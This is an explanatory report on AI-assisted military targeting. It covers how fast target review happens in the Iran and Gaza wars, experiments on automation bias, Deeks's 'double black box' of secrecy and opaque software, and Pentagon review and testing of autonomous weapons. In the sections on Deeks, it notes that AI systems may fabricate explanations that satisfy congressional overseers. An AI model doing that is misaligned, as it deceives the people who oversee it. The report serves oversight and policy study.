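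According to Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks during the Iran war. At 40 hours a week, those figures imply that work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to less than five minutes. He has a product to sell, and the figures cover preparing targets rather than approving them. But if he is even roughly right, the person who knows a target best may have spent less time on it than a lawyer would need to read the file.

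*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs the war, cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. One specialist working an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. A specialist would not normally examine every target, but could hardly examine even the difficult ones at that pace.

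Many of the targets struck on the first day had been reviewed earlier, which is the best reason to doubt that their reviews were short. CSIS writes that US forces began with Central Command's long-standing target list, so analysts may have spent days on a radar station years before anyone bombed it. That work becomes outdated, however, and reviewers still have to check what has changed, as the first-day strike on a school in Minab suggests.

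The later weeks are therefore a better test of how software affects review. After day 10, US forces settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and CSIS thinks the original list was running out, so more of the targets were probably new. At 400 targets a day, reviewing each for an hour requires 17 people on duty around the clock. The Pentagon could easily staff that, and it could show that the review happened by publishing the median review time for new targets.

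### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegation of hurried review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Intelligence officers told +972 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. The officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm the target was male, although they knew some of the names were wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites one officer who said they added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

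At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 10,000 names in seven eight-hour shifts. What reviewers checked matters as much as how long they took. Checking that a suspect is male would catch the mistake if a woman were using a fighter's phone, but not if a male baker had the same name as a fighter.

Israel disputes this account. In 2024 its military told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the military has also said human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have no logs of their reviews. Much of Israel's answer is compatible with the officers' account, since a person who approves a name after looking at it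 for 20 seconds has made the final decision.

In Gaza, the rules for strikes changed as well as the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a report that Israel raised from 1 to 15 the number of civilians it would accept killing in a strike on a senior Hamas operative. Even a reviewer who applied the new rule slowly and carefully would have approved strikes that the old rule forbade.

### Experiments on automation bias

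More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They made a first guess, received advice from what they were told was either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

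People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make matters worse, by moving officers from knowing very little about AI to the stage at which people trust it too much. How people used the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's testing was described.

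*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which kind an unmarked image was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random before they decided whether to fire a missile at the target. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

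Those participants were members of the public or students, and an experienced analyst may be harder to sway. Doctors are a better comparison because they are also trained professionals making decisions about people's lives. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a chatbot. The group that received errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group that received correct advice throughout.

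None of these experiments had one person review hundreds of targets in a shift, so they can't show how much worse the bias becomes at the pace of the Iran campaign. There is also evidence that people catch some of the machine's errors. In an interview on Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf described a case from Gaza in which a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for a payment as a weapon's payload. The error put people on a target list, but someone noticed it. Khlaaf worries that nobody will double-check under time pressure. A military could test this cheaply by running the aircraft experiment on its own analysts with time limits of 20 seconds, ten minutes and an hour.

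### When speed protects people

Supporters of targeting software reply that although it leaves reviewers less time, it can give them better information. A Palantir tool searches around each proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the US military's global no-strike list, and because that list can be out of date, commanders can add sources such as phone locations and recent photographs. They also choose how far to search and how often to repeat the check. A person who had to go through all that material without the software would probably skip most of it.

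Slow review can also lead to deaths, because a fighter can kill many people while a military waits for approval to strike. The retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days, because the rules sometimes required certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that in the Iran war AI cut the time to send threat warnings to US aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A military can speed up these warnings without shortening its legal review of targets.

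It is harder to establish whether the software has made strikes more precise. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven reached Somalia, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

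Neither part can be attributed to Maven, because President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied, shortly before Maven arrived, and because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Still, the figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced harm. They also point to a problem with measuring only precision. If software halves the deaths per strike but the military carries out three times as many strikes, 50% more people will die.

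During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and a third lost his arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. On Shabibi's account, the software had found a real vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as hostile.

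Missile defence is the clearest case for leaving a person out. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, too little time for anyone to check a file. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, so defenders also had to deal with many at once. But in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. People can review such a weapon's settings before a battle and its errors afterwards. A strike on a building that will still be there the next day doesn't require the same speed.

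The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Under that standard, lack of time could excuse a ship's crew under missile attack but not a headquarters that chose to bomb 1,000 targets in a day.

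### Legal checks at machine speed

If people can't keep up, one answer is to write their judgment down beforehand and have a machine apply it to every attack. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system of this kind for AI agents in general, with a chapter on defence. It would work in five steps:

1. The military registers each autonomous system under the name of an accountable officer.
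2. A planner writes the mission orders in the usual format and pairs paragraphs with rules a computer can apply, such as a permitted area, period and class of target.
3. An officer approves the orders, and the system records who set the limits.
4. Before each action, a component called a legal interlock tests the action against the rules. It then allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a named commander.
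5. The interlock records its verdict, the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that investigators can later establish who authorised what.

The interlock could run on a chip inside a drone and keep working when the radio link fails. For especially serious attacks, the rules could require separate approval from the interlocks of several officers. The interlock would go further than the automated legal reasoning that Maven reportedly offers, which a busy officer can ignore, because the drone could not fire without the interlock's approval.

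The proposal suits rules with definite answers. A computer can establish in milliseconds whether a truck is inside a permitted area, provided the drone knows where it is. It can't so easily decide whether the deaths of two neighbours would be excessive in relation to destroying one launcher, because the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A planner could set a fixed limit on deaths, but the same limit would apply to a launcher about to fire on a city and to one rusting in a shed. Similarly, checking the data's fingerprint would detect a forged map but pass a genuine one that was ten years old, unless someone had also written a rule about age.

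Referring difficult cases to a commander could reserve human time for them. If the interlock referred 5% of 1,000 targets, reviewing each of those 50 for an hour would need only two or three people at once. Safety would then depend on which cases the interlock referred, and a commander in a hurry would be tempted to set the threshold for referral high. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing among the questions still open. Their worked example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, a setting very different from a crowded street. The record may be the most useful part for oversight, and a military could start keeping it now without letting any machine approve an attack.

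### The Pentagon's claim that humans decide

The Pentagon responds to all these concerns by saying that people remain in charge. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Lyngaas reported. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the war, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same statement, he praised AI for cutting processes from hours or days to seconds.

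Both parts of Cooper's statement can be true, because a human decision can take a second or a week, and he did not say how long people spent on theirs. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control. They were questioning the quality of the approval, not whether it took place. Several bills would require human judgment, but Just Security observes that they do not specify how much time and information that judgment needs.

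Phalanx counts as autonomous under the Directive, but nobody approves each of its shots. A Pentagon official therefore put the claim too broadly in telling Lyngaas that, under the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

For strikes on land, the Pentagon could support its claim with records that reveal no tactical secrets. The software that routes files between reviewers can record when each reviewer opened a file, when they approved it and how often they rejected one. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the targets were excellent or that reviewers weren't checking them carefully. Airport security services test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed and counting how many they catch. A military could test its reviewers the same way with false targets, stopping each one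 before it reached a pilot, and tell its oversight committees what share the reviewers caught.

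## How official secrecy and opaque software combine

A legislator who wants to know how carefully officers reviewed a target must ask officials who can keep the answer secret. If the legislator also asks why the software proposed that target, the officials may not know. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former lawyer at the National Security Council, examines this problem, which she calls the double black box, in her 2025 book.

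### The two boxes

The outer box is official secrecy. When governments hide national security decisions from foreign enemies, they also hide them from voters, most legislators and most judges. Even officials with security clearances see only part of what goes on. *The Double Black Box*, a podcast interview about the book of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is allowed to read files on nuclear secrets but not on counter-terrorism.

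The software's reasoning is hidden from everyone, including the operator, the commander and the company that built it. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a huge collection of numbers, often billions, and usually no single number stands for "barracks" or "school". Its engineers can read every number and still be unable to explain why it labelled a particular building a barracks.

Deeks's concern about the outer box predates her work on AI. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) writes that governments misuse secrecy to hide bad or self-serving policies, incompetence and lawbreaking, and to avoid having to defend their decisions. Presidential rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and she takes the ban as a sign that officials have done so. She argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that opaque software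 makes these abuses harder to detect. Overseers must now also work out whether the use of a particular tool was lawful, how good its advice was and who is to blame for its errors.

Overseers can cope with either official secrecy or opaque software on its own. When a person makes a secret decision, a cleared investigator can question that person. When opaque software is public, such as a program that reads X-rays, outsiders can run it on thousands of cases and count the mistakes. Neither method works when software is both secret and opaque, because nobody can explain its output and very few people are allowed to test it.

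Suppose 5% of the buildings a program marks as military are really civilian. An overseer who reads the files on three of the marked buildings, picked at random, has an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of seeing no mistakes, even if the files would reveal every one. With 60 files, that chance falls to about 5%. A committee that sees only a few files, especially ones the agency picked, learns almost nothing about how often the software is wrong.

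### Four barriers to one answer

In practice, an overseer may meet four barriers, and different people can lift each one.

| Barrier | What it can hide | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The strike file and the weapon's test results | The president, or officials with authority to declassify |
| Restricted-access programme | A sensor, tool or operation, and sometimes its existence | The senior officials who control the access list |
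| Trade secret | The training data, the model's design and the company's own tests | The company, or the government if its contract gives it the rights |
| Opaque model | The reason for a particular output | Nobody by order, though engineers can recover part of it by experiment |

To enter a restricted-access programme, a person needs both a security clearance and a place on the programme's access list. Some of these programmes are what Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy*, calls deep secrets, in which a small group of officials hides the fact that it is hiding anything. Outsiders therefore can't ask about them. With a shallow secret, the public knows that the government is withholding something, but Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, argues that shallow secrets can be just as harmful. For years, for instance, Americans knew that their government was killing suspected terrorists with drones, but they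 didn't know enough about how it did so to judge whether the killings were legal.

Suppose US forces bomb and destroy a building in a foreign town, and a congressional defence committee sends a staff lawyer to find out why. The Pentagon publicly calls the building a command post. The lawyer is cleared to read the classified file, which shows that targeting software gave the building a score of 0.91, an analyst agreed and a commander approved the strike.

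According to the file, a second source confirmed the target. That source belongs to a restricted-access programme, and the lawyer doesn't have access. The committee's chair may have it, depending on what the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, but can't discuss the source with the lawyer and may have nobody else to help assess it.

The lawyer next asks why the score was 0.91. The Pentagon refers the question to the company that supplied the software, which replies that its training data and design are trade secrets. The Pentagon may not have them either. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, quotes the book's warning that companies could "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". The Pentagon could have bought the right to inspect the data and design when it signed the contract, but it has less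 bargaining power once its forces depend on the software.

Finally, suppose the company cooperates and its engineers rerun the model, changing one detail at a time. When they erase a lorry from the courtyard, the score drops to 0.40, so the model probably relied on the lorry, though they still can't tell what it identified the lorry as. Some models can also write an explanation, but Deeks warns in the interview that a system may fabricate one. The engineers also need the original data to run the experiment, but they can't see it because some of it came from the restricted programme. The people who hold the data can't do the experiment themselves because they can't run the model.

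### Courts

Relatives of people who died in the building could sue, but they would probably lose before a judge considered whether the strike was lawful. Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which means showing that the defendant has injured them or is about to. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, survived five air strikes in Syria in 2016 and alleged that his own government had put him on a kill list. In 2019 a judge dismissed his case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. Two years later an appeals court ruled that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him.

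Kareem could hardly have shown that without the government's records. A survivor of an attack by an autonomous weapon would have an even harder case to prove, because no official would have chosen him as a target.

The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in 1953, after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the equipment. Deeks cites a 2010 count of more than 400 state secrets cases since that ruling.

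Judges also decline to second-guess military choices that they regard as political questions. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen for this reason. The ruling left the matter to Congress, but one of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, wrote in a separate opinion that congressional oversight was "a joke".

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have fared little better. Condon found that courts let the government withhold records about waterboarding and about its legal authority for drone killings without asking whether the conduct was lawful. In 2014 an appeals court reversed one of the drone rulings she criticised and ordered the release of a legal memo about killing an American citizen, partly because officials had already discussed its reasoning in public. Condon proposes that the more plausible an allegation of illegality is, the stronger the case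 for disclosure should be. That would help less with faulty software, because a fatal error may not break any law.

Deeks expects little from the courts, but she hopes that judges in ordinary cases, such as disputes over welfare benefits, will refuse to accept "I don't know" as an explanation of what an algorithm did, and so push the industry to build software that people can explain.

### Reporters, leakers and whistleblowers

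Although journalists can't declassify anything, they can find people who will talk to them. The Pentagon has made this harder since September 2025, when it told reporters to pledge not to release information they gathered there without approval, even if it was unclassified (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Pentagon's revised press access restrictions violate earlier order, says judge*, 2026). In October it said it could revoke the passes of journalists who solicited secrets, and in some cases unclassified information, from unauthorised staff. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, and reporters from the others gave up their passes (Singh, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*, 2026).

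The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down the rules, ruling that they were vague and discriminated against disfavoured viewpoints. He noted that the Pentagon had replaced the departed reporters almost entirely with people who promised favourable coverage. He wrote that, with the country newly at war with Iran, the public needed information "from a variety of perspectives about what its government is doing", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*.

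The Pentagon then moved reporters to an annex and barred them from the main building without an escort. Friedman ruled in April that the revised policy violated his order. Later that month an appeals court let the Pentagon require escorts during its appeal, AP (2026) reported. Friedman halted the escort rule in June, but the appeals court reinstated it in July while the appeal continued. The court reasoned that a rule applying to every reporter was probably not unlawful retaliation against one newspaper.

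Newspapers can still publish when their reporters are escorted, but an officer who might have mentioned in a corridor that target reviewers were overworked is unlikely to say so in front of an escort. Still, some of the most detailed reporting on AI targeting never depended on access to the building. Israeli officers described Lavender to +972, for example, and a survivor described the strike on farm workers during the 2019 raid in Syria.

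Leaks can get past both classification and restricted access, but leakers risk severe punishment. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone warfare. The documents showed that in one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. Deeks grants that officials who fear leaks may decide more carefully, which is close to Colaresi's argument about later disclosure. But leaks happen at random, can do harm and may mislead because they show only part of a programme.

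The legal alternative is to complain to an inspector general, who can pass the complaint to a congressional committee if it seems credible. Deeks writes that this process rarely works as intended, partly because the law doesn't stop agencies from revoking a whistleblower's security clearance. AI adds another difficulty, because there may be no one who knows enough to report a pattern of errors. An analyst may learn that a bombed building was a clinic without knowing that the software often confuses clinics with barracks, while an engineer at the software company may know about the confusion but not that anyone bombed a clinic.

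### Inspectors general and allies

Inspectors general work inside a department but investigate it with some independence and report to both Congress and the department's head. The Pentagon's inspector general can obtain classified files, seek access to restricted programmes and subpoena documents from contractors. The office is therefore better placed than a court or newspaper to bring together the data and the model, and it could hire engineers to run the tests.

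The Pentagon's inspector general's office also has weak protection. The law lets the Secretary of Defense block an investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, although he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. Patel notes deep cuts to oversight staff across the government and wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for internal watchdogs, require some of them to specialise in AI and have them report directly to its committees.

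Allies see some American secrets because they fight alongside US forces and share intelligence with them. In the interview, Deeks suggests that partners such as NATO members could ask how US systems work and make their cooperation depend on the answers. In 2025, Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The strikes continued, so an ally's refusal may keep it from assisting strikes it considers illegal without changing American policy. Intelligence from foreign partners can also make oversight harder, because the executive regards leaks of it as particularly damaging and is especially reluctant to share it with Congress.

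### Deeks's remedies and her critics

Since official secrecy keeps the public out of the outer box, Deeks looks for "secrecy surrogates" who can enter it on the public's behalf. Some are insiders with clearances, such as congressional staff and government lawyers. Others are outsiders whose help the government needs, such as allies, technology companies, and states and cities. Giving reasons in public can improve decisions and deter abuse, and in *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2019) asks what happens when the government cannot reveal its reasons. An official who must justify a decision to a surrogate has an incentive to think it through, even if the public never hears the justification.

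Her main proposal is a law modelled on the one for covert action, in which the United States tries to influence events abroad without acknowledging its role. The president would have to personally approve the riskiest uses of AI after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and involve government lawyers before engineers build a system. The military would explain to the public why it uses AI in its decisions and possibly how it tests the data.

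A board of experts with access to classified information would check the results. One model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes. This model is vulnerable to dismissals. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

Most of these measures address only the outer box, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein pointed out when he interviewed Deeks. She agreed that Congress probably can't open the inner one directly. But if committees regularly asked why a system chose one target over another, officials would have a reason to demand software whose choices could be explained. Congress could also cut off funding for a system until it was accurate enough. Asking why carries a risk that Deeks identifies, since software can produce a false explanation that satisfies a committee. Committees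 would be safer asking for error rates, and for reruns such as the one with the lorry.

Patel supports reporting to Congress but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve, whereas targeting software may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to say which decisions trigger a report, and whether it wants raw data, case studies or simulations. It would also need people who can understand this material, and oversight staff are scarce. According to Deeks's earlier article, the House intelligence committee had about two dozen staff to oversee 107,000 intelligence workers, or roughly one for every 4,500.

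Patel also suggests publishing unclassified summaries of agencies' lists of high-impact national security AI systems. An October 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile these lists each year but did not require them to publish them. As precedent, she cites the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required the government to review that court's important opinions for release, and the published versions, though redacted, showed the public how some long-hidden programmes worked.

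The panel that discussed the book at the University of Virginia in September 2025 raised different doubts, summarised in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. Martin Lederman of Georgetown asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs fundamentally from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. An agency can't directly observe an informant's thinking either, but a flawed model can repeat its mistakes on a scale no informant could match.

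Lederman's other criticism is more damaging to Deeks's remedies. He said that intelligence officials under President Trump must tell the president what he wants to hear or lose their jobs, and the same pressure weakens the government lawyers she relies on. Rozenshtein added that a president could use AI to monitor whether federal workers were following his priorities. Such monitoring might also identify potential whistleblowers before they went to an inspector general.

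Asaf Lubin of Indiana University expected that AI would soon outperform people at most tasks and upset current assumptions about how to govern it. Deeks had assumed in the book that such AI was not imminent, but she told Rozenshtein that it would worsen the double black box rather than make it obsolete.

She has become less hopeful about technology companies. In 2020 she argued that their expertise and their customers' expectations would lead them to challenge the government, though she acknowledged that those with government contracts might hold back. By the time of the panel she thought they had lost interest in the ethics of their technology. Patel doubts the companies will restrain national security agencies, because they promote military AI and warn against regulating it, though some set conditions on how armed forces may use their models.

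### When software leaves the better record

Rozenshtein also raised with Deeks the argument that people are black boxes too, because they invent reasons for what they did, sometimes without realising it. She replied that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which is harder to do with a machine.

Investigators can rerun software thousands of times and change the details, for example to see whether it would still have recommended a strike if a lorry hadn't been there. They can't rerun a commander's decision, although he can answer follow-up questions. These reruns are possible only if the military has saved all the software's inputs, along with the exact version of the model and its settings. Some models produce their answers partly at random, so investigators may need many runs to learn how likely a given answer was. If the Pentagon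 replaces its models every few months, it must keep the old ones working.

The record must also include what the analyst saw and did, because a perfect copy of the software's output doesn't show why the analyst agreed with it.

Even software that anyone can read may contain judgments its programmers made without noticing. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write code to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide, for example, whether a few seconds of speeding counted. The law on excessive civilian harm leaves far more to interpretation than a speed limit does, so investigators would need the designers' reasons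 as well as their code.

None of this helps oversight unless someone outside the chain of command has a security clearance, is on the access list and has the legal right to run the model. The Pentagon could include that right in the contract before it buys the software. If it waited until after a bad strike, it would have to ask the supplier for evidence that could embarrass them both.

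## How a weapon is approved before it is used

The Pentagon has the most power over a supplier before accepting a weapon, which is also when its rules for autonomous weapons require most of their evidence. In a hypothetical case, the operator of a drone carrying an explosive charge marks an area on a map and sets a two-hour limit. The drone circles the area, looks for lorries carrying rocket launchers and dives into the first one it finds, without anyone choosing that lorry.

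### Which weapons need senior approval

Every US weapon goes through ordinary checks, including tests and a legal review. For some autonomous weapons, the Directive adds what War on the Rocks calls "two extra rounds of review", one before formal development and one before fielding. The drone needs them because its operator has approved a type of target rather than a particular lorry or convoy.

A small change could remove the requirement. If the drone sent back a picture and waited for the operator to select the lorry, it would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. The US test depends on intended use, so the drone would stay exempt even if an engineer could switch off the waiting step. However, a commander would need approval before switching off that step.

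Some fully autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review too. The Directive exempts supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts weapons that disable equipment without lethal or physical force, such as jammers. A third exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even against attacks that are not sudden or massed. The drone might therefore avoid senior review if it escorted a convoy of robot supply trucks under an operator's supervision and attacked only equipment. A lorry counts as equipment, but the exemption does not address the driver who is usually inside.

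In 2023 Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. The Directive requires officials to document any claim that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but it does not say who decides. A working group of Pentagon officials, which supports the reviewers, gives advice on the question if a military service or agency asks for it. The people building a weapon therefore have considerable influence over whether senior officials examine it.

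### What the reviewers must verify

Three officials must approve the drone each time. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, joins them before fielding. The US Department of Defense gives them these points to verify:

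| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Controls, training and procedures have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to its limits, or stop or ask for instructions | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
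| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the risk and the consequences | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for new conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have measured performance and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators understand the weapon's limits and its controls |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
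| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Only the first list has a separate item for bystanders. When the finished drone arrives, the officials have to rely on the tests and the legal review to learn whether it endangers bystanders in practice.

The lists contain no maximum error rate. The Directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the officials decide in private how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

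The drone might also reach reviewers late. The Directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field, so a drone bought ready-made may need only the second, before fielding. By then the company has settled the design and may already have built thousands. Calling the drone a prototype would not avoid the second review, because the Directive counts any operational use as fielding, though not experiments or exercises.

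If there is an "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The Directive does not define the phrase or say when a waiver expires. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and their checklists. Testing and legal review are still required, but the senior officials do not check that work. Congress now requires notification of waivers.

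### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy, and the revision did not add it.

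With the drone, the commander makes most of that judgment before launch. He needs to know who uses the roads, how soon that information will go out of date and how often the drone mistakes a water tanker for a rocket launcher. He might reasonably approve a two-hour flight over empty desert but refuse a ten-minute flight over a market town.

A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility allows different levels of control for different weapons. Phalanx would be useless against a fast missile if someone had to approve each shot, but a rule loose enough for Phalanx would be dangerous for a drone that hunts lorries.

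But a flexible rule is hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition. A legislator can't easily show that a commander used too little judgment if no document states how much was appropriate. The reviewers could solve much of this problem by attaching conditions to each approval, such as a maximum area, a maximum flight time and permitted terrain. Commanders must already use each weapon in line with its approval, so anyone who violated those conditions would break a specific rule.

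### What testing can show

Developmental tests show whether a weapon meets its design requirements. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble war. For the drone, testers might drive launchers, farm lorries and buses around a range while soldiers send drones without warheads to find the launchers.

Suppose the drone picks the wrong vehicle in a proportion *p* of its attacks. If each test is independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* tests is:

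P(no mistakes) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A drone that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake. After 300 perfect tests, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 perfect tests.

Those results apply only to conditions like the ones on the range. Six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, four times of day and ten types of vehicle make 1,200 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 360,000 flights. Testers don't need that many, because a result at noon is a good guide to the result at two o'clock, and simulations can add many cheap trials, though only under conditions their programmers thought to include.

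A good average can also hide a bad result in one setting. If the drone makes mistakes in 1% of attacks in the desert, where the Pentagon tested it, and 10% in towns, where it did not, and a fifth of its attacks take place in towns, its overall error rate will be:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The simplest protection is to keep the drone out of towns. The Directive also requires someone to monitor a fielded weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use, and to arrange more tests when those changes call for them. This works only if someone notices the changes, which is difficult if the drone's confidence score is as high for an unfamiliar vehicle as for one from the test range.

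Enemies will deliberately create new conditions. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors stop recognising them as military targets. The disguise stops the weapon from attacking a tank, which is bad for the army using the weapon but harmless to civilians. Retraining the software to attack vehicles covered in tyres could be more dangerous, because it may then also attack a lorry delivering tyres to a garage. Testers would need to repeat the old tests on civilian vehicles as well as run new ones on disguised tanks.

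Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the services buying the weapons would judge the tests. The services still run the tests, but the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee. A cheap drone might fall outside that oversight. The Directive would still require realistic tests, but the service that wants the drone would judge the results.

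Testing a weapon prevents accidents only if someone has the power to hold the weapon back until the manufacturer fixes the faults found, and is willing to use that power. After Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.

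### Legal review

International law requires many countries to examine new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure.

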